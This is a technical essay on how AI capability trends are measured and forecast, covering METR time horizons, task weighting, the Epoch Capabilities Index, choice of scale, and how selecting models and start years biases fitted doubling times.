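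If every task has equal weight, the average is the chance that the system passes a task picked at random from the suite. If every task family has equal weight, it is the chance that the system passes a task picked at random from a randomly chosen family. METR uses a weighting between these two, in which each task's weight is proportional to the inverse square root of the number of tasks in its family.

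The best weight depends on how much each extra task in a family adds to what the others already show. If the results of any two tasks in a family have a correlation of ρ, then n tasks carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. That is n tasks if ρ is 0 and a single task if ρ is 1. Setting the expression equal to √n gives ρ = 1/(√n + 1), so METR's rule is exactly right if the correlation is 0.33 in a family of four and 0.2 in a family of 16. Nothing guarantees those values, but the rule is a sensible compromise when nobody knows the correlation.

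This choice hardly matters in practice. Barry reported in a March note for METR that dropping the weights changed time horizons by less than 10%, which moves the work-month date in the running example by at most a month.

### Which tasks are in the suite

Removing a task gives it a weight of zero, and the effect depends heavily on which task is removed. METR's suite includes 66 very short tasks, known as SWAA, most of which take people less than a minute. Barry found that dropping all of them changed the horizons by less than 10%. By contrast, dropping the 34 tasks with public instructions and solutions cut the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%. For most other systems, the change was 5–10%, in either direction.

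The public tasks are one of the 66 SWAA tasks, 28 of the 157 tasks in HCAST (a collection of mostly longer software tasks) and all five RE-Bench problems. RE-Bench accounts for almost the whole drop. Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on four of the five problems:

| RE-Bench problem | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
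| Writing code in Rust for programming contests | 25% | 100% |
| Small-scale scaling-law experiment | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a model's embeddings | 50% | 100% |

These eight-hour problems are in a part of the suite with few other tasks. Each also appears, from its label, to be the only task in its family, which would give it full weight.

Opus 4.6 might have seen the answers to the public tasks, although Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench material. The model is also good at optimisation problems in general, and RE-Bench consists of them. Leaving out the public tasks therefore removes both tasks that could have leaked and a type of work at which the model excels. Comparing public and private tasks of the same type and length would be a better test for leaks.

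Leaving out the public tasks also affects the growth rate, because it shortens the horizon of Opus 4.6 by a much larger percentage than those of most older systems. In the earlier example, cutting only the later system's horizon by 40% would raise the doubling time from 4 months to 4.6 and the wait for a one-work-month horizon from 15 months to 21.

A few tasks had a large influence on the first suite's results too. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 pointed out that the best systems of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which the suite had 14 tasks. At a success rate near 50%, that gives a standard error of 13 percentage points, and solving one more task raises the rate by 7 points. Many of the tasks were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises. METR had published their topics, and AI companies were already training their models to do well on them.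 A company could have lengthened its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

The success curve uses results at every task length, so the headline number depends on more than those 14 tasks. shash42 reproduced the exponential trend using only each system's overall accuracy, the list of task lengths and a fixed slope. A METR employee, replying in a personal capacity, explained that this works because the task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and accuracy on them has risen at a roughly constant rate. Another employee, an author of the original paper, ranked the limited number and range of tasks near the top of the reasons people overrate time horizons.

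Fitting a curve adjusts for how many tasks a suite has at each length, but not for their subjects. If most two-hour tasks are about cybersecurity and most eight-hour tasks are about optimisation, a system that is weak at one and strong at the other will get a misleading curve, and adding more tasks of the same types won't correct it.

### Replacing the suite

METR released a new version of the suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that most tasks in the original had taken people eight hours or less, and that there were few left that AI systems could fail. The new version added longer tasks and dropped some flawed ones. According to Metavert, the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Even so, within weeks METR described the new suite as nearly saturated.

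The estimated trend also became faster. *METR time horizons now 10x year* compares the old growth rate of about 3.3 times a year (doubling every 7 months) with a recent rate of ten times a year (doubling every 3.6 months). METR had already suggested in 2025 that progress had sped up, but based that on only six systems.

Changing the task suite can make the trend steeper even if progress hasn't sped up. Suppose the new tasks lower the older system's horizon by a third and raise the newer one's by half. The ratio between the two horizons grows by a factor of 2.25, or 1.2 doublings, and the doubling time falls from 4 months to 3.3. To separate this effect from real acceleration, an analyst can fit the trend to the same systems on both suites before adding any new ones. METR publishes both sets of estimates for systems released up to November 2025, so the comparison is possible for those systems.

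The update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026 widens the range of both subjects and task lengths. Newsroom America reports that it includes open-ended tasks and tasks that require judgement, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The exponential trend continued on some other capabilities, and models remained stronger at coding than at judgement.

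Such results are hard to combine into a time horizon. If an analyst pools tasks that every system fails with tasks that the best systems usually pass, the horizon depends mostly on how many of each there are. Separate results for checkable work and for judgement would be more informative, but would leave no single number to extrapolate.

### Averaging benchmark scores

The same problem arises when an analyst combines whole benchmarks. The table gives invented scores for two systems and summarises them in several ordinary ways.

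| | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 95% | 60% | A |
| Benchmark 2 | 40% | 45% | B |
| Benchmark 3 | 12% | 30% | B |
| Arithmetic mean | 49% | 45% | A |
| Geometric mean | 36% | 43% | B |
| Median | 40% | 45% | B |
| Average rank (1 is best) | 1.67 | 1.33 | B |
| Geometric mean of failure rates | 30% | 54% | A |

The arithmetic mean gives every percentage point the same weight, so A's 35-point lead on the first benchmark outweighs everything else. The geometric mean depends on ratios, so going from 12% to 30% counts for more than going from 60% to 95%. An analyst who uses the geometric mean also has to choose whether to average success rates or failure rates. Averaging failure rates favours A, which fails an eighth as often as B on the first benchmark.

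The geometric mean has one advantage, which is that dividing each benchmark's scores by a reference score never changes the relative gap between models. Suppose the analyst divides each score by the human score, which is 95%, 90% and 30% on the three benchmarks. The arithmetic means become 0.61 for A and 0.71 for B, so the order flips. The geometric means both rise by the same factor, to 0.56 and 0.68, so B stays 21% ahead. The drawback is that a single score of zero makes the whole average zero, and zeros are common on new and difficult benchmarks.

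A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. With three benchmarks, this is the same as the median. Both methods limit the effect of a single unusual result, but they can also hide progress, because the lowest scores usually come from the hardest benchmarks, where the next improvements are likely to appear.

Using ranks removes the need to decide what a point on each benchmark is worth, but a system's rank depends on which other systems are included. If two more systems are added to the table, scoring 80% and 70% on the first benchmark and below both A and B on the others, B drops to fourth place on the first benchmark. Its average rank worsens to 2, which puts A ahead with 1.67. Average ranks also can't show how fast systems are improving, because the best system on a benchmark ranks first whatever its score.

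All of these averages work poorly over long periods. Once systems score 95% on a benchmark, it can add almost no further growth to the average, and replacing it with a harder one makes the average fall. Most systems have also been tested on only some of the benchmarks, so averaging whatever scores exist favours systems tested on the easy ones.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, tries to solve both problems by estimating the difficulty of the benchmarks along with the ability of the systems. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which is similar to item response theory but treats a whole benchmark as one item. It predicts that system m will score

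σ(α(C − D))

on benchmark b, where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A system scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep slope, so scores go from near zero to near 100% over a small range of capability.

This links systems that have no benchmark in common. For example, suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

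1. System X scores 88% on the easy benchmark. The logit of 88% is 2, so its capability is 2. It scores 50% on a hard benchmark, which must therefore have a difficulty of 2.
2. System Y scores 73% on the easy benchmark, for a capability of 1, and 12% on the hard one. The logit of 12% is −2, so α(1 − 2) = −2 and the hard benchmark's slope is 2.
3. System Z has taken only the hard benchmark and scores 88%. Then 2(C − 2) = 2, and its capability is 3. It would probably score 95% on the easy benchmark.

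Real scores never fit this neatly. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 systems and 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible system-benchmark pairs. They left out systems with three scores or fewer, because these do little to link benchmarks. A program then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values.

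The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues settled this by giving a benchmark called WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and every other system follows from

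ECI = 130 + 20 · (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

The index is still a weighted average, but the weights come from the fit. Each benchmark, taken alone, would imply some capability for a system. Close to the best fit, and ignoring the penalty, the system's overall capability is the average of these values with weights of

(α · p(1 − p))²

where p is the system's predicted score. With equal slopes, a benchmark on which a system scores 50% counts 28 times as much as one on which it scores 95%. This is how the index copes with saturation. It also means that the mix of skills behind the number changes over time, as systems master some benchmarks and Epoch adds others.

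Epoch refits all systems and benchmarks together when new results arrive, so a system's ECI can change even if its own scores haven't. The estimates for the newest benchmarks are the least certain. Ho and colleagues think the difficulty of these benchmarks is probably overestimated, because few systems do well on them yet. If so, the first system to do well on one may look more capable than it is.

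### One dimension of ability

The formula gives each system a single capability score, which implies that a system better at mathematics is also better at everything else. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but assume it for simplicity.

The formula predicts scores fairly well on benchmarks with plenty of data, explaining 81% of the variation on average where more than 40 systems had scores. Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, and worse on GeoBench, which requires interpreting images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that the companies had trained for different things.

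They also tested the index against METR's results. A line fitted to about 60% of the systems predicted the logarithm of the others' time horizons with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks with enough data. Combining benchmarks clearly reduces noise. This result is weaker evidence for a single underlying ability, because newer systems tend to be better at most things, and any two measures that rise over time will be correlated.

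Specialised systems suffer most from the assumption. Epoch warns that they may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their field, and it publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model might perform in mathematics like a typical system with an ECI of 160 while its overall ECI is 155. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so the difference isn't trivial. (Whether equal steps on the index mean equal progress is a separate question, and *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure has this property.)

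One safeguard is to repeat an analysis with an index built differently. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, used the ECI to measure how outdated the AI models in academic studies were, and found that the median study tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available. As sensitivity checks, they also used Chatbot Arena's crowdsourced ratings and the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. But three indexes that all weight coding and mathematics heavily could agree and still measure ability at other work poorly.

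### Averaging growth rates across domains

An analyst can also estimate a trend for each domain and then average the trends, instead of combining scores. METR found that time horizons outside software show similar exponential growth but are at different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

Suppose a system has a one-hour horizon in three domains, and the horizons double every 3, 4 and 12 months. After two years they are 256, 64 and 4 hours. The "typical" growth rate depends on the average:

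| Summary | Horizon after two years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the horizons | 108 hours | 3.6 months |
| Median horizon | 64 hours | 4 months |
| Geometric mean of the horizons | 40 hours | 4.5 months |
| Arithmetic mean of the doubling times | 14 hours | 6.3 months |
| Slowest domain | 4 hours | 12 months |

The arithmetic mean of the horizons eventually depends almost entirely on the fastest domain. The geometric mean grows at the average of the three growth rates, measured in doublings per year (4, 3 and 1). Averaging the doubling times gives slower growth, because the slowest domain's very long doubling time raises the average. In the running example, using the mean doubling time instead of the median would delay the forecast for reaching a work-month from 15 months to 24.

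The median is a reasonable summary of a varied set of domains, but it depends on which domains are included. If an analyst splits coding into three benchmarks and leaves office work as one, the median will mostly reflect coding. This matters because the domains with the most benchmarks may also be improving fastest. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration in three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in these fields are easy to check automatically, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning, and Epoch cautions that AI progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

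The right average for forecasting when AI can do a particular job depends on how the job uses different skills. If a firm can give the coding to an AI system and keep people for the rest, the growth rate for coding is enough. If the system has to do every part itself, the date it can do the job depends on the slowest domain, however fast the average is growing.

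## Logarithms and other changes of scale

After reducing each system to one number, the analyst plots the numbers against time and chooses a scale for the vertical axis. The table shows five invented systems, released a year apart, on three scales. The success rates come from METR's formula with a slope of 1.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Growth looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
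| 50% time horizon, in hours | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | accelerating |
| Doublings since year 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | steady |
| Success rate on one-hour tasks | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% | 94% | slowing |

The rows describe the same systems, and anyone who has one row can calculate the other two.

Any series that keeps rising can be turned into a straight line, or a curve that bends up or down, by changing the vertical scale. If y(t) is the measure at time t, then y never takes the same value twice, so there is a function g that turns each value back into the date when it occurred. Plotting g(y) instead of y gives g(y(t)) = t, which is a straight line. Plotting the square of g(y) gives a line that bends upwards, and plotting its square root gives one that bends downwards. Calling a trend "linear" or "exponential" is therefore meaningful only if the analyst also states the scale.

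The scale affects the forecast as soon as someone extends a straight line. In the running example, a system with a 12-hour horizon and a 4-month doubling time had a predecessor a year earlier with a horizon of 1.5 hours. A straight line through the logarithms reaches a work-month in 15 months. A straight line through the hours rises by 10.5 hours a year and takes almost 15 years. (It also puts the horizon of two years ago at minus 9 hours, which is a good reason to reject it.)

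Two forecasters could both predict "exponential growth" in AI time horizons and mean different things, because one may be describing the horizon in hours and the other its logarithm. In its April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI fitted curves to the natural logarithm of METR's time horizons. The curve it calls linear is therefore ordinary exponential growth in hours, and the one it calls exponential is, as Epoch points out, double-exponential in hours. Starting from one hour, one doubling a year gives 16 hours after four years. If the number of doublings per year itself doubles (1, 2, 4, 8), the result is 32,768 hours, or about 16 work-years.

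### Percentage points and odds

Raising a success rate from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds of success by 1.5, from 1 to 1.5. Raising it from 90% to 98% multiplies them by 5.4, from 9 to 49, although the gain is two percentage points smaller. The first improvement removes a fifth of the failures and the second removes four-fifths.

Percentages have to flatten near 100% even if ability keeps growing. If the log-odds of success rise by r a year, the success rate p rises by

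r · p(1 − p)

a year. With r = 1, that is 25 percentage points a year at 50% success, 9 at 90% and 2 at 98%. A benchmark curve that levels off near the top is what steady progress looks like on this scale, so it isn't evidence of a slowdown.

Log-odds remove this distortion only if scores can range from 0% to 100%. On a test with four options per question, guessing gives 25%. For one of its indexes, Epoch first subtracts the guessing rate from the score, then divides the result by the gap between the guessing rate and the highest attainable score. A rise from 40% to 55% on a four-option test then becomes a rise from 20% to 40%, which multiplies the odds by 2.7 instead of 1.8. If 3% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect system scores 97%, which limits its log-odds to 3.5.

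Log-odds also magnify noise when scores are near 100%. With 200 independent questions, the standard error of the log-odds is 0.14 at a score of 50% and 0.5 at 98%.

No scale can separate systems that answer every question correctly. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) shows this with simulated examinees whose test becomes too easy for them. As the share of perfect scores rose from 0.2% to 7.4%, the number of distinct ability estimates in the top fifth fell from about 370 to 113. The drop was nearly the same on a standard unbounded ability scale and on a bounded one, because examinees with identical answers get identical estimates, and only harder questions can separate them.

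### What a logarithm does to a fitted trend

Analysts usually fit a trend by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the data. Each gap is a number of hours if the data are in hours, but represents a ratio if the data are logarithms of hours.

Suppose four systems, released a year apart, have horizons of 1, 4, 16 and 64 hours. An exponential curve with a 6-month doubling time fits them perfectly on both scales. The table shows the fitted doubling time when one of the horizons is off by a factor of two.

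| Horizons (hours) | Exponential fitted to the logarithms | Exponential fitted to the hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 16, 64 | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| **2**, 4, 16, 64 | 7.1 months | 6.0 months |
| 1, 4, 16, **32** | 7.1 months | 9.6 months |

On the log scale, both errors are one doubling and change the slope equally. On the raw scale, the error is 1 hour for the first system and 32 hours for the last, so the last error counts 1,024 times as much once squared. In the bottom row, the raw fit puts the first system at 2.4 hours instead of 1, which adds almost nothing to the total squared error. The forecast from the log fit reaches a work-month 15 months after the last release, while the forecast from the raw fit takes 23 months.

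On the raw scale, the last few systems determine the fitted curve. This affects studies such as *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), which fits an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons without taking logarithms.

Least squares works best on a scale where the typical error is the same size for every point. For time horizons, that is roughly the log scale. METR wrote in January 2026 that its error bars had historically been a factor of about two in each direction, but were wider for current models such as Opus 4.5. A factor of two is a few minutes for an early system and many hours for a recent one. The interval for Opus 4.6 (5.3 to 66 hours) spans 3.6 doublings, compared with two for a typical older system. Weighting each system by the inverse of its squared error would give Opus 4.6 about 30% of an older system's weight, so an unweighted log fit still gives it too much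 weight.

### What "twice as fast" means on an index

Epoch AI reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. A claim like this compares two slopes. Suppose an index C rises from 120 to 130 in two years and to 150 in the next two:

| Scale | Start | After 2 years | After 4 years | Speed in the second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
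| C | 120 | 130 | 150 | 2 times the first |
| (C − 100)/2 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 2 times the first |
| 2^((C − 120)/5) | 1 | 4 | 64 | 20 times the first |
| log₂((C − 110)/10) | 0 | 1 | 2 | the same |

All four scales put the systems in the same order. The ratio of the two slopes stays the same under a change of unit or zero point, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not under a nonlinear change of scale. The third row approximates the result of converting the ECI to hours, at five ECI points per doubling of METR's horizon.

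To get from the index to a claim about ability, an analyst needs an argument like this:

1. A single ability explains the systems' scores on all the benchmarks.
2. The fitted formula recovers that ability, apart from an arbitrary zero and unit.
3. On the recovered scale, the later slope is twice the earlier one.
4. Therefore, ability has been growing twice as fast.

The second premise is the most doubtful. Epoch AI says the scale is linear, so that in theory a gain of ten points is equally impressive at 100 and at 140, and it treats relative changes in slope as faster or slower progress. (It also warns that other things people care about may not be linear in the ECI.)

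The standard objection comes from educational testing, where the psychometrician Frederic Lord made it in 1975. An analyst can replace ability with any increasing function of it, adjust the formula to match, and fit the data exactly as well. For the ECI formula, let A = e^C and B = e^D, where C is the system's capability and D the benchmark's difficulty. Then

σ(α(C − D)) = A^α / (A^α + B^α)

Using C or A gives the same predicted score for every system on every benchmark, so no benchmark result can favour C over A. But if C rises in a straight line, A rises exponentially.

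Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, replies that test results contain more than a ranking. Suppose system b scores the same on a hard benchmark as system a does on an easier one. The gain in ability from a to b then exactly offsets the increase in difficulty. If the gain from c to d offsets the same increase, that is a reason to call the two gains equal. They are equal differences on the C scale but only equal ratios on the A scale, which is an argument for C.

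The argument holds only if the same gains count as equal whichever step in difficulty is used. In the simplest version of the theory, the harder of any two benchmarks also has to be harder for every system. Ballou thinks real tests are highly unlikely to meet these conditions exactly, and that it is hard to check whether they do. The ECI can meet them only approximately, because coding benchmarks are relatively easier for Claude models and image benchmarks are relatively easier for Gemini models.

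Even a perfect scale of this kind may not measure what the user cares about. Ballou imagines a firm that rotates thirty workers among thirty machines and records each pair's daily output. A measurement theorist uses the output to put the workers on a scale with equal steps. An engineer with a stopwatch finds that output is the share of time the worker is working multiplied by the share of time the machine is running. The theorist's scale is the logarithm of the engineer's, so workers who are busy 25%, 50% and 100% of the time are equally spaced on the theorist's scale but not on the engineer's. Both scales are valid, and the firm has to decide which one matters.

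Scaled scores on school tests can look odd. On an American achievement test that its publisher scaled with item response theory in 1981, average scores in mathematical computation rose by 186 points from first to second grade and by 3 points from ninth to tenth. Taken literally, these scores mean that children learned 62 times as much in the earlier year. Ballou thinks people are right to be suspicious of such scales.

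### Whether the ECI predicts anything else

A scale can also be justified by how well it predicts outcomes that weren't used to build it. METR's time horizon is the obvious candidate because it uses an external unit, human time. Nguyen and Fithian compare it to the Lexile framework, which did something similar for reading ability. They note that the ECI has no such unit, which lets it combine many benchmarks but makes it harder to interpret.

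Ho and colleagues found that the 50% horizon in minutes is roughly

exp(3.69 · C − 4.58)

where C is capability before Epoch's rescaling. GPT-5 has a C of 2.65, which gives 181 minutes, compared with METR's 137. The horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of C, or about 4.5 points on the public index. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At five points per doubling, that is a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to what METR's own measurements show.

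The correlation is good evidence that the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon rise together, but weaker evidence that equal steps on one are equal steps on the other. Two measures can be strongly correlated even if the relationship between them is curved. For example, the numbers from 1 to 10 and their squares have an R² of 0.95, although the steps between the squares grow from 3 to 19. The formula's R² is lower, at 0.85, so the relationship it describes could easily be curved too. Epoch also found different accelerations on the two measures, 90% on the ECI and 40% on METR's horizons. If the ECI were exactly linear in the logarithm of the horizon, the same systems and the same breakpoint would give the same ratio on both. But the two breakpoints are six months apart, so the difference isn't strong evidence of a curve.

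*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistician who has worked with METR and Epoch, reports a tighter fit. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index with extra internal benchmarks, and a straight line from that index to the logarithm of the 50% horizon had an R² above 0.99. The post predicted horizons for Claude Mythos Preview of 40.3 hours at 50% success and 5.5 hours at 80%.

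METR then published results for an early, pre-release version of the model. The 50% horizon was above 16 hours, too long for the suite to measure, and the 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, shorter than predicted. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* points out that the index value belonged to the later launch version, which the UK's AI Security Institute had found to be substantially better on some cybersecurity tests, so the relation remains untested for that model. The predictions also depend on the choice of benchmarks. When Anthropic recalculated its index with 11 evaluations instead of 25, the predicted 80% horizon for the launch version fell to 4.6 hours.

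Training compute offers another external check on the scale. Ho and colleagues expected capability to rise linearly with the logarithm of compute within each of three families of Meta's Llama models, and fitted a slope for each family. The slopes ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, so gaining five ECI points took about three times as much compute in one family and almost six times as much in another. The check is rough because each family has only four models.

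There is therefore some evidence that equal steps on the ECI correspond to roughly equal multiples of human task time. If so, when the index rises twice as fast, the time horizon doubles about twice as often. This doesn't necessarily mean that AI systems are becoming useful, or dangerous, twice as fast. Even the link between time horizon and ability varies along the scale, since tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI.

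### Choosing the scale for a decision

An analyst should first identify the quantity that matters to the decision, then choose a scale on which equal steps represent equal changes in that quantity. For example, a company that pays a fixed price to repair each failure saves ten repairs per hundred tasks when the success rate rises from 50% to 60%, and eight when it rises from 90% to 98%, so percentage points are the right scale for that company.

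Another company has one engineer who can repair ten failures a day. It can delegate 20 tasks a day at a 50% success rate, 25 at 60%, 100 at 90% and 500 at 98%. For this company, going from 90% to 98% is worth 80 times as much as going from 50% to 60%, and the right scale is one divided by the failure rate.

To test a proposed scale, the analyst can pick two equal steps on it, one low and one high, and ask whether the decision-maker values them equally. Going from 1 hour to 2 and going from 100 hours to 200 are equal steps on a log scale. If the decision-maker values the second far more, the log scale is wrong for describing how much progress matters. It may still be the best scale for fitting the trend, because the errors are multiplicative. The analyst can then fit on the log scale and convert the forecast to the decision-maker's units before calling it fast or slow.

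When nobody can say what quantity a score measures, the analyst can still report how many months later a second system matched the first system's score. This lag is the same on every scale that ranks the systems in the same order.

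## Choosing which models and years enter the trend

Companies release small, cheap models alongside their strongest ones. A trend line fitted to all of them describes the average release, and it can flatten when companies release more small models, even if the strongest keep improving as fast as before. Most forecasts are about the strongest systems, so analysts usually plot only some models. They may keep only record-setters (models that beat every earlier one), follow one developer's main releases, or plot the best score available on each day.

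### The best score is partly luck

Models that set records tend to look better than they are, because every measured time horizon contains some error, and error has probably raised the highest measurement. Suppose five equally able models have independent, normally distributed measurement errors with a standard deviation of half a doubling, which is about what METR's typical error bars of a factor of two in each direction imply. The highest of the five measurements will on average be 1.16 standard deviations, or about 0.6 doublings, too high.

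| Equally able models | Expected error of the best-looking one | Shift in the forecast date, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 doublings | 1.1 months too early |
| 5 | 0.58 doublings | 2.3 months too early |
| 10 | 0.77 doublings | 3.1 months too early |
| 20 | 0.93 doublings | 3.7 months too early |

A constant bias changes only the trend's level. But if the number of close competitors rises from two to ten over 24 months, the bias grows by half a doubling. Six real doublings then look like 6.5, and the doubling time appears to be 3.7 months instead of 4. Larger errors on recent models also make the doubling time look shorter.

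The bias in METR's data is probably smaller than in the table, because all models attempt the same tasks. An unusually easy task raises every model's horizon, and errors that all models share don't change which one looks best.

Keeping only record-setting models also discards accurate measurements that would correct earlier overestimates. If one model's horizon is measured at twice its true length, the next model's true horizon can be almost twice as long as the first's and, even when measured accurately, still fall short of the record. Following a developer's main releases avoids this problem because a model's score doesn't affect whether it is included.

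### Epoch's four data sets

In its April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI prepared the data for each measure in four ways:

- **Record-setters.** Each point is a model that scored strictly higher than all earlier ones. Epoch and METR have usually worked this way.
- **Named releases.** These are the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants.
- **Daily maximum.** Every day has a point, which stays at the latest record until a model beats it.
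- **Daily interpolation.** Every day has a point, but the score rises in a straight line from one record to the next.

If each release is one data point, a year with ten records counts for more than a year with two. Interpolating between records to get daily values prevents frequent releases from looking like fast progress. However, if there were 12 records in two years, the 730 daily points still come from only 12 measurements, and an analyst who treated them as independent would get a standard error roughly eight times too small.

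All four versions supported Epoch's main conclusions that progress had accelerated on three measures but not on the fourth, an index built from the WeirdML tasks. A change of slope would be hard to detect in the WeirdML data because they include only about a year of models from before the first reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering.

Epoch also compared its candidate curves after leaving out one model at a time or, in the daily series, a tenth of the days. A curve stayed among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns. Several accelerating curves did well on each of the first three measures, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for any particular new rate.

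Leaving out one model changes the trend most when that model is at either end. Suppose 12 models are evenly spaced over two years, and all but the last lie on a line with a 4-month doubling time. If the last is one doubling above the line, the fitted doubling time is 3.7 months, and dropping that model restores it to 4. The same error in a model near the middle would hardly change the slope. With only six models over one year, a last model one doubling too high would shorten the fitted doubling time to 3.2 months.

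### The first year of the trend

METR's published doubling times depend heavily on when the trend starts. The table applies several of them to the running example, in which a system has a 12-hour horizon and the target is one work-month.

| Models included | Task suite | Doubling time | Wait for a work-month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Original | 212 days (7 months) | 27 months |
| Since 2023 | 1.1 | 131 days | 16 months |
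| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 14 months |
| Since 2024 | 1.1 | 89 days | 11 months |

On the original suite, starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 brings the forecast date forward by 13 months. Replacing the suite brings it forward by another three months. The start date therefore affects the forecast more than any of the corrections to human times or success curves in the earlier sections.

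Recent models are more relevant if the pace has changed, but a short period gives a noisier slope. If each horizon has an independent error of s doublings, the standard error of the slope is

s / √Σ(x − x̄)²

where x is a model's release date in years and x̄ is the average date. Suppose a new model comes out every two months, s is half a doubling, and the true doubling time is 4 months:

| Length of the trend | Models | 95% range for the doubling time |
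|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 | 2.7 to 7.5 months |
| 2 years | 12 | 3.4 to 4.8 months |
| 4 years | 24 | 3.8 to 4.2 months |

An analyst who fits a trend to one year of data could easily find that progress had sped up or slowed by a third when its rate had not changed. Choosing a start date because progress seems faster afterward makes this worse. It in effect puts a breakpoint in the trend and discards all the earlier data.

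### The bend at Claude Mythos Preview

Analysts can also keep the older models and fit two lines that meet at a breakpoint. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Mythos Preview model shows how much this ratio depends on the breakpoint's location.

Anthropic used the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It plotted only record-setting Anthropic models, each at its best-scoring settings, and tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

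The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint one model later, at Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are only two months apart, so an error of two points in one score changes the slope between them by 12 points a year. The Opus 4.6 result also fails a leave-one-out check, because removing Mythos Preview leaves no models after the breakpoint.

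Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model. Anthropic tested the slope ratio by leaving out groups of models and families of benchmarks, and described the ratio as relatively stable. Anthropic considered the selection of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty.

The ratio mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that its trend had bent upwards, but that AI assistance had not doubled the pace. It gave four reasons:

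1. Staff who had worked on the advances said in interviews that they owed little to AI. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but kept the details confidential.
2. The slope up to Mythos Preview could reflect only the help that earlier models had given, so it said nothing about the new model's effect on research.
3. Staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but research also requires computing power. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger.
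4. Early claims that the model had made major research contributions by itself turned out to be exaggerated.

Later in April, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.7 about one point above the line through its models up to Opus 4.6, within the error bars. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the same line. Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it didn't set a record and didn't affect the slope ratio. Including only record-setters therefore left out the best new evidence that the old trend was continuing.

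Both results make sense if Mythos Preview was a one-off jump, perhaps because it belongs to a larger class of model than Opus. At the old pace of 13.6 points a year, a 5.8-point jump equals about five months of progress, so it brings every forecast date forward by that much. Doubling the slope would instead halve the wait. In the running example, the wait for a work-year (2,000 hours) would fall from 30 months to 25 with the jump, and to 15 with the doubled slope.

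### METR's November 2026 assessment

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to unreleased models and internal data, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

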